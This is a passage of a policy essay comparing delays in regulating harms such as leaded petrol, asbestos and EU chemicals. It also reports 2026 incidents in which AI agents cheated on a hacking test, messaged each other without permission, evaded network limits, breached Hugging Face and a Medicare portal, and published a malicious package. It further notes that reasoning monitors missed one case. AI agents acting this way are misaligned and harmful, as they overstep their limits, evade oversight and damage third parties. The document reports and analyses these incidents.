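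Developers also decided what to make public. In early September a group of researchers reported that OpenAI agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees said that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which doesn't answer the claim about executives. It argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents and promised to publish its own framework.

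### The signals OpenAI missed

OpenAI had several opportunities to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note for other agents on an internal software service, and others began to reply. The next day an agent looked for a file using a Hugging Face credential that someone had exposed online. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the internal service as a message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.

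On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. A week later the agents' activity knocked out the software service. OpenAI took it offline, repaired it and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

About six and a half weeks passed between the late-May observation and the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance, and that the early signals should have prompted a faster response. Its account describes a company without clear rules on who should raise an alarm and who could stop a test. It does not describe a decision like the one in the Robodebt pilot, where a manager chose not to send a troubling brief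 upwards.

OpenAI was already using automated monitors to read the written reasoning of many of its agents, but not in these tests, where they would probably have helped. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

### What the developers concluded

OpenAI identified four behaviors that contributed to the Hugging Face breach. Agents cheated to get a high score, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the hacking test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the breach.

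Much of the attack was also pointless. Most agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but they had read a public description of the test and inferred that the grading would also check their method. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

Training probably made the cheating worse. OpenAI found that training had rewarded attempts to probe the test system, and that these attempts became more common during a training run that helped produce the main model. The missing safeguards also contributed. In later tests, the models tried to compromise infrastructure less than a hundredth as often when OpenAI added the instructions and software it uses with the models in its public products.

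In July Anthropic called its cases closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models described the real systems they found as part of the exercise. By September Anthropic had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they dismissed evidence that the systems were real and took reckless risks to finish the task.

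The change rests largely on experiments with Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the malicious package. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation, and they judged 79% of it to have come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly judged the systems to be real in its written reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. When the researchers added stronger signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged the possibility more often but went ahead about as often as before. Telling it bluntly that the target was on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by the original route.

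These experiments greatly weaken the innocent explanation, but they don't show that the model knew it was doing harm. Anthropic found no evidence of deliberate dishonesty, and warns that edited transcripts cannot fully reproduce the original situation. It also searched its training data for the source of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. Two newer models behaved better in a simulated repeat, but still took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

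Anthropic found a general problem with monitoring when it tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the internet as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen did catch it.

### Voluntary changes and outside evaluators

After the breach, OpenAI paused some training, delayed its Astra model and extended its monitoring to tests that use tools. Staff who receive the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new system that blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test and alerts a person.

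Both companies also let in outside investigators. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They wrote that, apart from exceptions they identified, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But Fortune reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, which excludes the missed signals of May and June and the events of 19 July, when agents gained control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. The public depends mainly on OpenAI's account of what happened outside that period.

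METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It runs for at least eight weeks, covers records from outside the dates of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information.

Both companies later made longer-term arrangements, known as embedded evaluation. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto the reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication.

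These terms are much better than those the US Bureau of Mines worked under in 1924, when Ethyl could block the bureau's papers on leaded petrol. But the companies accepted these terms voluntarily, and a developer with something to hide could legally refuse them.

### Rules and proposals in the United States

Most of the responses to the incidents do not yet oblige anyone to do anything.

| Step | Date | Status in early December 2026 |
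|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | In force, but written before the incidents |
| Australian security advice on AI agents | 24 July 2026 | Guidance |
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | 28 July 2026 | Request to the US government |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Published October 2026 | Draft |
| Australian regulator and reporting rules | Announced 10 November 2026 | Bill due in 2027 |
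| Amodei's plan for federal legislation | November 2026 | Proposal |

The European Union's AI Act has its own reporting duty, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. Most of the incidents listed in the California law involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach injured nobody and would be hard to fit into any of these categories.

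The letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared a week after OpenAI's disclosure. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed it, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The letter is about how fast AI systems might improve their successors, so it would not by itself change how companies secure tests or report break-ins.

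Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, with support from Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. Amodei opposes a general pause. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes a law that would require developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators, and would let the government block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

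Some of this plan applies directly to the incidents. An evaluator inside OpenAI who was free to look at training runs might have asked about the message board in May. The waiting period is less relevant, because the agents broke into outside systems while companies were testing them, and companies would presumably keep testing during the wait.

### Australia's response

Australia had begun to act before the Medicare breach became known. On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, published advice on AI agents in response to the Hugging Face attack. In late August federal and state leaders agreed to work on national AI laws, which Albanese said would come early the next year (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*). The breach later influenced what the government plans to include in those laws.

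Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, did not inform the Signals Directorate until five days after OpenAI's email arrived, and the public learned of the breach on 24 September. On 10 November, two months after the email, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review that followed the breach, without publishing the findings behind them.

Albanese told reporters that the recommendations included mandatory reporting by AI companies, but Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the text as telling the government only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Albanese also promised a regulator that could test models and impose significant penalties, and the government will consider making it a crime for a company to fail to prevent serious misconduct by its AI. The government plans to introduce the rules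 as part of a bill in 2027, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

The length of the reporting period is still undecided. TimesLIVE notes that new Australian laws already require firms to disclose an intrusion within 72 hours. Had that limit applied to OpenAI from the day it found the Medicare breach, it would have had to report the breach by 14 August, 27 days before it did. Anthropic would have roughly met the limit, since it told its victims on the third day after identifying its first three cases. Neither company had a legal duty to tell Australia, and both told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome such a duty.

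OpenAI is unlikely to face consequences for the Medicare breach. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current law, but no court has considered the question. The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued when the breach became public that governments should first consider enforcing existing laws against computer intrusion. Those laws usually depend on what a person intended, so they are difficult to apply when nobody told the agent to break in. The proposed offense would avoid this problem because it would depend on whether the company had taken enough care to prevent an intrusion.

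Using the same four dates as in the other cases, we can so far measure only the early part of the delay. Australia has no binding rule on AI agents yet, so the decision and effect delays have no end dates. Because the review's findings are secret, nobody outside the government can tell what cause it accepted.

### Are the companies writing their own rules?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court, and the law would override some state laws. Anthropic replied that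 the wording on state laws was not precise enough and that it would rewrite it.

Sacks feared rules that would burden competitors, while the advocates feared rules that would not burden Anthropic enough. Amodei's plan would restrict Anthropic's own training, which suggests it is not purely self-serving, but a large company can afford compliance more easily than a small one. The companies' influence over which facts reach lawmakers is easier to see. OpenAI chose the dates that outside investigators examined, and promised its own disclosure standard after Reuters exposed an incident it had kept quiet. As with Kehoe's laboratory, the firm with the most to lose controls much of the evidence, although OpenAI and Anthropic have published far more damaging material about themselves than Ethyl did.

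Another objection is that debating powerful AI distracts from ordinary engineering mistakes. After Anthropic's disclosure, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos wrote that the Anthropic and OpenAI incidents were mainly containment failures, and that long-established security practices still decide the outcome. Much of the evidence supports this. Anthropic's models needed only an open connection and basic techniques, and the company agrees that proper isolation would probably have prevented its incidents. OpenAI resumed its tests three days after an outage its agents had caused.

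Anthropic replies that models should behave safely even when other protections fail. The Medicare breach supports this, because the agent was looking for information online and could not have done its task without internet access. OpenAI's agents also got through a barrier that the company had tested, by finding flaws that nobody knew about. Better engineering would have prevented most of the known cases, but it becomes harder to rely on as agents get better at finding mistakes.

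### Warning shots so far

OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot", and the term fits the other incidents too. A *warning shot* is a limited but conspicuous incident that makes a larger danger credible to the public and to governments. The harm in these incidents was limited. Agents exposed credentials, copied private files and deleted some records, and several companies had to repair their systems. As far as is known, nobody was hurt and no essential service stopped. Whether warning shots lead to better rules is disputed.

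The incidents also do not qualify as AI-enabled systemic failure, which requires harm to spread through a shared system. Hospitals and patients did not depend on the Medicare portal's statistics from day to day. The Hugging Face agents did act as a group, and some of their messages influenced hesitant agents to continue, so their behavior resembled a systemic failure more closely than the damage did.

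Two cases came closer, because they involved services that many other organizations rely on. Developers around the world download models and datasets from Hugging Face, and an attacker who controlled its servers could in principle have altered those files. Most software written in the programming language Python draws on the public repository where Mythos 5 published its package. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that ran the package belonged to security companies, which install new software to check it for threats. The repository's defenses removed the package within about an hour, and it is not known to have reached any ordinary user.

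## What lengthens and shortens the delay

The table divides the seven cases into ten harms and compares them by the same four dates. A dagger (†) marks a disputed date or one for which another choice would be reasonable. Delays are in years.

| Harm | Early warning | Established cause | First binding rule | Measured fall | Recognition delay | Decision delay | Effect delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
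| Ozone depletion | 1974 | 1988† | 1987† | 2000 | 14 | −1 | 13 |
| Leaded petrol, United States | 1922 | 1977 | 1973 | 1980 | 55 | −4 | 7 |
| Asbestosis, Britain | 1898 | 1930 | 1931 | 1955† | 32 | 1 | At most 24 |
| Asbestos cancers, Britain | 1935† | 1965† | 1969† | 2021 | 30 | 4 | 52 |
| Flash crashes, United States | 1988† | 2010† | 2010 | Too rare to measure | 22 | −0.3 | Unknown |
| Robodebt, Australia | 2014 | 2019† | 2019 | 2021 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
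| Benefit recovery, Netherlands | 2017† | 2019 | 2019 | 2021 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Social media feeds | 2011† | 2026† | 2022† | None yet | 15 | −4 | Unknown |
| Companion chatbots | 2023 | None yet | 2023† | None yet | Unknown | Negative | Unknown |
| Break-ins by AI agents | 2026† | None yet | None yet | None yet | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Some of these choices matter a lot. Using the earlier dates for when the cause was established, 1976 for ozone and 2017 for Robodebt, changes the decision delays to 11 years and two years, respectively. The cause given for feeds is one court's finding, which no major scientific assessment has endorsed. The last row starts with OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure, although general warnings about uncontrolled AI are much older.

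### Do institutions wait for proof?

In five of the ten rows (ozone, leaded petrol, flash crashes, feeds and chatbots), the first rule came before anyone had established the cause, which contradicts the claim that institutions wait for proof. In four others, the rule came at the same time as the proof or after it, but the Australian and Dutch governments were not waiting for proof, because their own lawyers had already told them about the problem. Asbestos therefore fits the claim best, and even there Britain's first rules followed the proof within four years.

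Institutions can act before proof and still act late, as the United States did when it limited leaded petrol 51 years after the first warning. In the six rows with all four dates, the recognition delays add up to 138 years, the effect delays to about 100 and the decision delays to zero.

The zero makes governments look faster than they were, because the first rule was often too weak. If we count Britain's 1999 ban as the first real rule on asbestos cancers and use the 1976 date for ozone, the decision delays total 42 years and the recognition delays total 126. So the other claim is right that institutions were sometimes slow after they had proof, but most of the delay before the first rule came while the cause was still unsettled.

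### Who pays and who benefits

Rules that cost a few companies a lot and help many people a little tend to meet organized opposition and weak support. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a ban would cost ten manufacturers €10 million each and be worth €4 to each of 50 million people. The public would gain €200 million and the manufacturers would lose €100 million, so the ban is worthwhile. But each manufacturer has good reason to spend millions opposing it, while hardly anyone would spend an afternoon supporting it to gain €4.

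Leaded petrol fits this account well. The Oxford Lead Symposium describes a history of lead regulation in which vested interests fought to preserve the status quo, sometimes by corrupt means. Australia's minimum age for social media does not fit, because parliament passed it even though it imposes costs on a handful of very rich companies and spreads its benefits over a whole generation. Parents were already worried, so the benefit probably felt much larger to them than €4, and the main companies were foreign.

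A company that helped to create a harmful product can also come to benefit from its removal. General Motors helped to create leaded petrol, but it wanted the lead removed once its cars needed catalytic converters. DuPont had more to gain from a phase-out of CFCs once it expected to sell the substitutes. In both cases the benefit to the public was still spread across many people, but a powerful company now stood to gain as well.

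### Control of evidence

A producer that holds the data can delay recognition without having to disprove anything. Robert Kehoe's laboratory did this for leaded petrol, and two Australian departments did it when the ombudsman investigated Robodebt. The European Union's chemicals law tries to prevent this by requiring companies to supply safety data before they sell a substance. But the European Environmental Bureau, a network of campaign groups, reported in *Need for speed on chemical protections in Europe* (2022) that 93% of the company dossiers the EU's chemicals agency had checked lacked vital information on hazards or exposure. The agency tends to check the dossiers that worry it most, so the share among all dossiers is probably lower.

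Independent evidence helps, but it doesn't guarantee a quick response, and open data can remove only the part of a delay that secrecy causes. University chemists discovered the threat from CFCs, and the National Academy accepted the mechanism within two years. Factory inspectors and hospital pathologists also studied asbestos independently, yet recognition of the cancers took about 30 years. Asbestos companies suppressed some findings, but the main obstacle was that the cancers took decades to appear.

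### Substitutes

Governments find it easier to ban a product that people can replace. The first CFC rules covered spray cans but not refrigerators, and the American ban on chrysotile asbestos gave some chlorine manufacturers years to replace their equipment.

An available substitute does not always shorten the delay. Oil companies could have used alcohol or benzene instead of lead in 1925, probably at a higher price, but they kept adding lead to petrol. A rule can also produce the substitute. HFC-134a, a replacement for CFCs, went on sale only after the Montreal Protocol had created a market for it. A government that waits for a substitute may wait indefinitely if nobody invests in one while the cheaper product remains legal.

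### Standards of proof

A high standard of proof delayed action on asbestos in the United States, where a court struck down most of a ban in 1991 because the government had not shown that milder measures would fail. But a low standard doesn't seem to guarantee quick action. Case reports were enough to remove most of the medicines that Onakpoya and colleagues studied, yet the median wait for removal was still six years.

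The EU has gone further and reversed the burden of proof for some of the most dangerous chemicals. A company that wants to keep using one must show that it controls the risk, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. This is the opposite of Kehoe's rule for leaded petrol. But the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the risk management of dangerous chemical substances* found that the European Commission took an average of 14.5 months to draft decisions on these applications, although the law allows three.

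Companies that apply on time can keep using the chemical until the Commission decides, so they benefit from delay even though they bear the burden of proof. The European Ombudsman could not rule out that some of them deliberately submitted incomplete applications for this reason, and recommended that the Commission reject such applications promptly. The Commission attributed the delays to an unexpectedly large number of applications, new court rulings and disagreements between member states. Under either explanation, what the law permits while officials decide matters more than who bears the burden of proof.

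### Responsible bodies and agreement between states

Some delays occur because nobody has the authority to act. In 1925 the US Surgeon General had no authority to stop shipments of leaded petrol. In May 2017 a malicious program called WannaCry locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and demanded payment to unlock them. Britain, whose health service lost £92 million, reformed its own response to cyberattacks. Very little changed internationally because, according to the policy institute Chatham House, no institution had jurisdiction or a prepared procedure.

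Having a responsible body does not guarantee a quick response, however. The SEC had full authority over the stock exchanges and still took ten years to get its audit trail running. Robodebt had an ombudsman, a tribunal and two departments with lawyers, but only the bodies that ran the scheme could stop it.

The need for agreement between states is another obstacle, because a treaty binds only the countries that consent to it, so even those that expect to lose from it have to agree. National bans on CFC aerosols came nine years before the Montreal Protocol, whose first target was a compromise between the American and European positions. But a country acting alone can be much slower than countries negotiating a treaty, as happened with asbestos and leaded petrol. After the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986, governments took only five months to agree on two conventions,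 one on notifying other countries of nuclear accidents and one on helping them respond.

### Policy windows

Governments sometimes act suddenly on a problem they have ignored for decades, which none of these causes explains. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon argued that policy changes when three things coincide: people recognize a problem, experts have a workable solution ready, and the politics are favorable because, for instance, public opinion has shifted or a new government has taken office. Together they open a *policy window*, which usually closes quickly. People whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs prepare a proposal in advance and push it when a window opens.

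The trading pauses that followed the Flash Crash fit this account, because all three conditions were present. The audit trail addressed the same problem under the same politics, but no solution was ready, and it took far longer. The European directive on lead-free petrol also fits, because it depended on British and German concerns that happened to coincide.

Kingdon's account is better at explaining past decisions than at predicting new ones. A researcher who already knows whether a law passed can easily judge the politics favorable or unfavorable to match. To test the account properly, the researcher would have to judge all three conditions before knowing the outcome. The practical advice to have a solution ready before the crisis is less doubtful, because windows close and some solutions take years to design.

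### When crises produce international agreements

A comparative review of four crises, written with AI governance in mind, builds on Kingdon's idea. It asks why some crises lead to international agreements and others don't, and concludes that agreement is more likely under five conditions:

- an institution with technical expertise and diplomatic standing already exists
- the cause is clear
- the harm crosses borders
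- the political interests of the main countries are aligned
- a technical or policy solution is available

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979 but released very little radiation. The harm did not cross a border, and no treaty followed. The American nuclear industry set up a body through which plants inspect one another, which became the model for a worldwide association after Chernobyl. Fallout from Chernobyl spread across Europe, and workers at a Swedish plant detected it before the Soviet Union admitted to the accident. The International Atomic Energy Agency, to which both the Soviet Union and Western countries belonged, could draft the two conventions quickly.

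The review counts ozone as a success because institutions, solutions and political support were largely in place when the ozone hole was discovered. COVID-19 is a mixed case. Governments disputed where the virus came from and competed for vaccines, but they agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty and adopted one in 2025. The treaty has no direct means of enforcement, and the United States did not join.

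The conditions are plausible, but four cases can't establish them. Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and four cases cover at most four of these. In the review's account, Chernobyl and ozone met all five, so neither can show which ones mattered. The author chose well-known crises that people in AI governance often mention, and identified the conditions after the outcomes were known.

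The ozone case also fits the review's conditions less well than the review suggests. DuPont rejected a phase-out until March 1988, six months after governments signed the treaty, whereas the review portrays it as having profitable substitutes and supporting regulation beforehand. The substitutes and the political support therefore resulted partly from the agreement. COVID-19 led to a binding treaty even though several of the conditions were missing, so they may affect how strong an agreement is more than whether one is reached.

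Chatham House reached similar conclusions by comparing WannaCry, COVID-19 and the 2008 financial crisis. It attributes the rapid response to the financial crisis to four factors: the harm struck all the major economies at once, its cause was well understood, institutions already existed, and emergency powers were available. This only weakly supports the other review's conclusions, because the comparison is just as small and the two have one case in common.

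A longer list of cases gives some reason to doubt that the cause of a harm must be clear before institutions act. *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, rates 12 events or types of event on the harm they did and their relevance to the policy that followed. Opposition to genetically modified crops rose sharply in many European countries in the years after mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, and national bans nearly halted the crops in the EU. Neither event had much to do with the crops, and Dolly harmed nobody. The possibility that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory, however, produced no significant change in the rules on virus research. AI Impacts did not check all of its sources thoroughly, and other factors also turned Europeans against modified crops. Still, the list suggests that public alarm can change national policy even when people misjudge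 the danger, and that policy may change very little after a great deal of harm.

### What 462 withdrawn medicines show

Medicines provide enough cases to show whether delays have changed over time. Onakpoya and colleagues found that, among drugs launched after 1960, the delay between the first reported reaction and withdrawal did not consistently shorten. Replying in *Drug Safety*, Rawson grouped the same data by launch date and found that the delay had shortened dramatically.

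| Launch period | Number of drugs | Median years from launch to first report | Median years from first report to withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1961 | 187 | 20 | 16 |
| 1961–1975 | 131 | 8 | 5 |
| 1976–1990 | 75 | 3 | 2 |
| 1991–2013 | 69 | 1 | 1 |

Part of this improvement is a statistical illusion. The data include only drugs withdrawn by 2013, so the longest delay that could appear is ten years for a drug launched in 2003, but 60 years for one launched in 1953. The slowest withdrawals of recent drugs had not yet happened, so they are missing from the last row. This matters less for drugs launched between 1976 and 1990, which had at least 23 years to be withdrawn, so the fall from 16 years to two is probably largely real.

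The most likely reason that responses to harmful drugs became faster is that officials were made responsible for acting on reports of harm. Many countries set up agencies to monitor drugs only after 1961, when doctors discovered that the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects. Before then, a doctor could publish a report of a dangerous reaction, but no official had the job of acting on it.

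Comparisons between continents support this. Manufacturers or regulators withdrew 309 of the drugs somewhere in Europe but only 63 in Africa, which has slightly more countries. According to the World Health Organization, 39% of African countries lack adequate capacity to regulate medicines. However, some of the drugs may never have been sold in Africa, and Rawson points out that the data do not show where each one had been approved.

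Medicines can be withdrawn on better evidence without a longer wait. Among withdrawn drugs, the decision relied on case reports for 85% of those launched in the 1950s but only 64% of those launched in the 1990s. Over the same period the wait became shorter, perhaps because researchers learned to carry out formal studies more quickly.

### Chemical restrictions in the European Union

The EU's chemical restrictions are a good test of how slowly institutions act after a harm is proven, because the law separates the scientific assessment from the decision. A member state or the European Chemicals Agency proposes a restriction. Two expert committees then have about a year to assess the risks and the costs. After they give their opinion, the Commission has three months to draft a rule, and the member states vote on it. The whole process should take no more than two and a half years.

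In April 2022 the Commission published a list of chemicals it planned to restrict. *Restrictions Roadblock report* (Hermann, Duguy and colleagues, 2026), written for the EEB and the legal charity ClientEarth, tracks 22 entries on the list. The table gives the status of those entries after four years.

| Status in April 2026 | Entries |
|---|---|
| Not started | 7 |
| Announced | 1 |
| With the expert committees | 1 |
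| Waiting for the Commission's draft or the states' vote | 7 |
| In force | 5 |
| Dropped | 1 |

(The report's summary counts six restrictions as adopted, including one on chemicals in babies' nappies that never took effect.) The Commission missed its three-month deadline every time, by 13 to 47 months and by about 25 months on average. This delay came after the expert committees had finished their work, so a lack of proof can't explain most of it.

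The Commission argues that it has to analyze new information that companies send at the last stage. Hermann and colleagues say companies do this deliberately, withholding data from the expert committees and later using it to persuade the Commission that a rule would cost too much. They also found that the chemicals agency stopped considering some substances on the list for a different kind of control because a restriction was supposedly on its way.

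Both organizations campaign for stricter rules, and their estimate that delays to six restrictions caused 98,355 tons of pollution needs particular caution. They multiplied each chemical's yearly emissions by the length of the delay. This assumes that emissions would have stopped as soon as the Commission met its deadline, but most restrictions allow time for the vote and for companies to adapt. Lead in ammunition and fishing tackle accounts for 86% of the estimated total.

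The Commission does not dispute the missed deadlines, but it presents its record more favorably. In July 2026 it reported 11 restrictions adopted since 2022 and six more in their final stages, according to the EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026). That count probably includes restrictions already well advanced in 2022, which the campaigners counted separately.

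### Why collections of late responses mislead

People who collect histories of late action choose cases in which the warning was right and the response was late. Suppose scientists warn about 100 technologies, of which 40 turn out to be harmful and 60 harmless. Governments deal promptly with 30 of the harmful ones and take decades over the other ten. Someone who read a book about those ten might conclude that governments are always late, although they were late in only a quarter of the cases where the harm was real. The reader might also see no downside to acting on every warning, because the book would leave out the 60 harmless technologies.

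Harms that someone stopped early are easy to forget because little happened. In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration refused to approve thalidomide without better safety data, so the country avoided most of the birth defects seen elsewhere. For its case histories, the European Environment Agency chose specialists who had already studied their cases extensively, asked them all the same seven questions and had the chapters reviewed. This made the histories more reliable and easier to compare, but it could not correct for which cases were chosen. The second volume does include a chapter on false alarms, by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner.

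The seven cases compared here are all famous partly because something went badly wrong, so the table can show how delays arise but not how common they are.

Even the sample of medicines contains only drugs that were eventually withdrawn. Rawson puts these at around 2% of approved drugs in developed countries, and *How safe are new drugs?* found 4.2% for drugs approved in Canada between 1990 and 2009. The rest include safe drugs, drugs whose harms nobody has detected, and drugs that regulators kept on sale with warnings. For example, the diabetes drug rosiglitazone left the market in Europe, but Australia, Canada and the United States only restricted its use.

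The data behind the six-year median may also be missing quick removals. Bindel and Seifert (2026), in *US postmarketed drug removals*, counted 88 drugs that manufacturers had taken off the American market themselves and 78 that the government had withdrawn. Companies often gave no exact reason, and commercial and safety motives were sometimes mixed. Onakpoya and colleagues left out 75 products withdrawn for commercial reasons. If some of those companies were acting on an early sign of danger, the median overstates the delay.

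A better method is to fix the list of cases before anyone knows how they will turn out. The 22 EU entries come close to this, because the Commission chose them in 2022 and the campaigners then counted the fast and slow ones alike. Since nobody selected them for being late, they are stronger evidence than any of the famous histories that institutions act slowly even after harm is proven. They are not typical of all chemicals, however, because the Commission picked substances it already considered especially harmful.

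## When waiting for proof is reasonable

A government that acted on every early warning would restrict harmless technologies along with harmful ones. Rules also cost money, and the cost per life saved was very high for a few products covered by the 1989 American asbestos ban. If better evidence will arrive soon, a short wait can prevent an expensive mistake.

Mistakes in early rules can also be hard to correct. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) warns that early rules for a new technology can lock in its first designs, protect established companies from competitors, and stay in force after the technology has changed, because agencies find rules slow and legally risky to revise. Dickinson thinks lawmakers overreact to most new technologies and would rather leave AI to general law, such as liability for injuries and the rules against fraud. But general law mostly applies after someone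 has suffered harm and can show who caused it. For people who breathed asbestos dust, compensation came decades too late to prevent their cancers.

### Option value

*Option value* is the extra value a choice has because it leaves a decision open until people know more. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, applied the idea to wild land that can't be restored after development.

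Suppose a government can dam a valley this year or decide next year. From next year on, the dam would be worth 60. The wild valley would be worth either 100 or 10, both equally likely, and the government will know which by next year. If it ignores the fact that it will learn this, it compares the dam's 60 with the valley's average of 55 and builds now. If it waits, it will keep the valley if it is worth 100 and build the dam if it isn't, which is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 80 on average. The option value is 80 − 60 = 20, so building now makes sense only if having the dam a year earlier is worth more than 20.

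In general, if *A* and *B* are the uncertain values of the two choices and E stands for an average over the possible outcomes, the option value is:

E[max(*A*, *B*)] − max(E[*A*], E[*B*])

It is never negative, because someone who knows the outcome can always do at least as well as someone who has to guess.

The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck studied a similar problem in business, where a company can't recover its money once it has built a factory. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that the same formula covers both problems. Suppose a rule would make a factory install a filter that costs 100 and has no resale value. From next year on, the filter will prevent damage worth either 180 or 40, with equal probability. Installing it now yields 110 − 100 = 10 on average. Waiting yields 0.5 × (180 − 100) = 40, because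 the factory buys the filter only if the damage turns out to be large. The option value of waiting is 30, so regulators should impose the rule now only if the filter would prevent more than 30 of damage this year.

Irreversible harm is therefore a reason to act early, and irreversible spending is a reason to wait. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, notes that a single decision can involve both. For example, CFCs stay in the air for decades, as Willi and colleagues stressed, but a company that rebuilds its plant to avoid them can't get its money back. Because either mistake can be irreversible, deciding whether to wait requires comparing the harm done by acting too late with the money wasted by acting too early.

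### When waiting is cheaper

Suppose that acting now costs 10 and prevents all harm. Waiting a year reveals whether the harm is real, which has a probability of 0.3. If it is real, damage *D* occurs during the year and the government then spends the 10 anyway. If it is not, the government spends nothing. Waiting is cheaper on average when:

0.3 × (10 + *D*) < 10

This holds when *D* is below about 23.

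| Damage during the year | Cost of acting now | Expected cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *D* = 10 | 10 | 0.3 × 20 = 6 | Wait |
| *D* = 30 | 10 | 0.3 × 40 = 12 | Act now |

The evidence is equally weak in both rows, so its strength alone can't show whether to wait.

The calculation assumes that the evidence arrives on time and settles the question, and that action works completely and costs the same a year later. It also assumes that the government cares only about the average outcome and has no cheaper half-measure. Relaxing these assumptions can reverse the answer. If the damage is 10 a year and the study takes two years, waiting costs 0.3 × (10 + 20) = 9, which is still cheaper than acting now. If the study takes three years, waiting costs 12 and is more expensive. Most of the physical harms in this comparison took decades to be recognized.

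A rule that is easy to undo has the same effect. If the government could recover 8 of the 10 after learning that the harm was not real, acting now would cost 10 − 0.7 × 8 = 4.4 on average. That is less than the cost of waiting even when *D* is 10.

Waiting also has no option value unless somebody is gathering evidence. Congress never funded the research on leaded petrol that the 1926 committee requested, so the United States learned very little from waiting while the harm continued.

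### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of the precautionary principle have published many examples of regulators who supposedly overreacted. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), Hansen and Tickner collected 88 of these examples from books, articles, websites and interviews, and checked each against the scientific literature. Most of the examples came from a few authors.

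Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if it met two criteria. A regulator must have taken measures against a suspected risk, and later evidence must show with at least "high confidence" (67–95%) that the activity did not pose that risk. They relied on international scientific reviews where these existed, then on national reviews, and otherwise on individual studies. A tally of their case list gives these totals:

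| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| No regulator acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics considered only one of several risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

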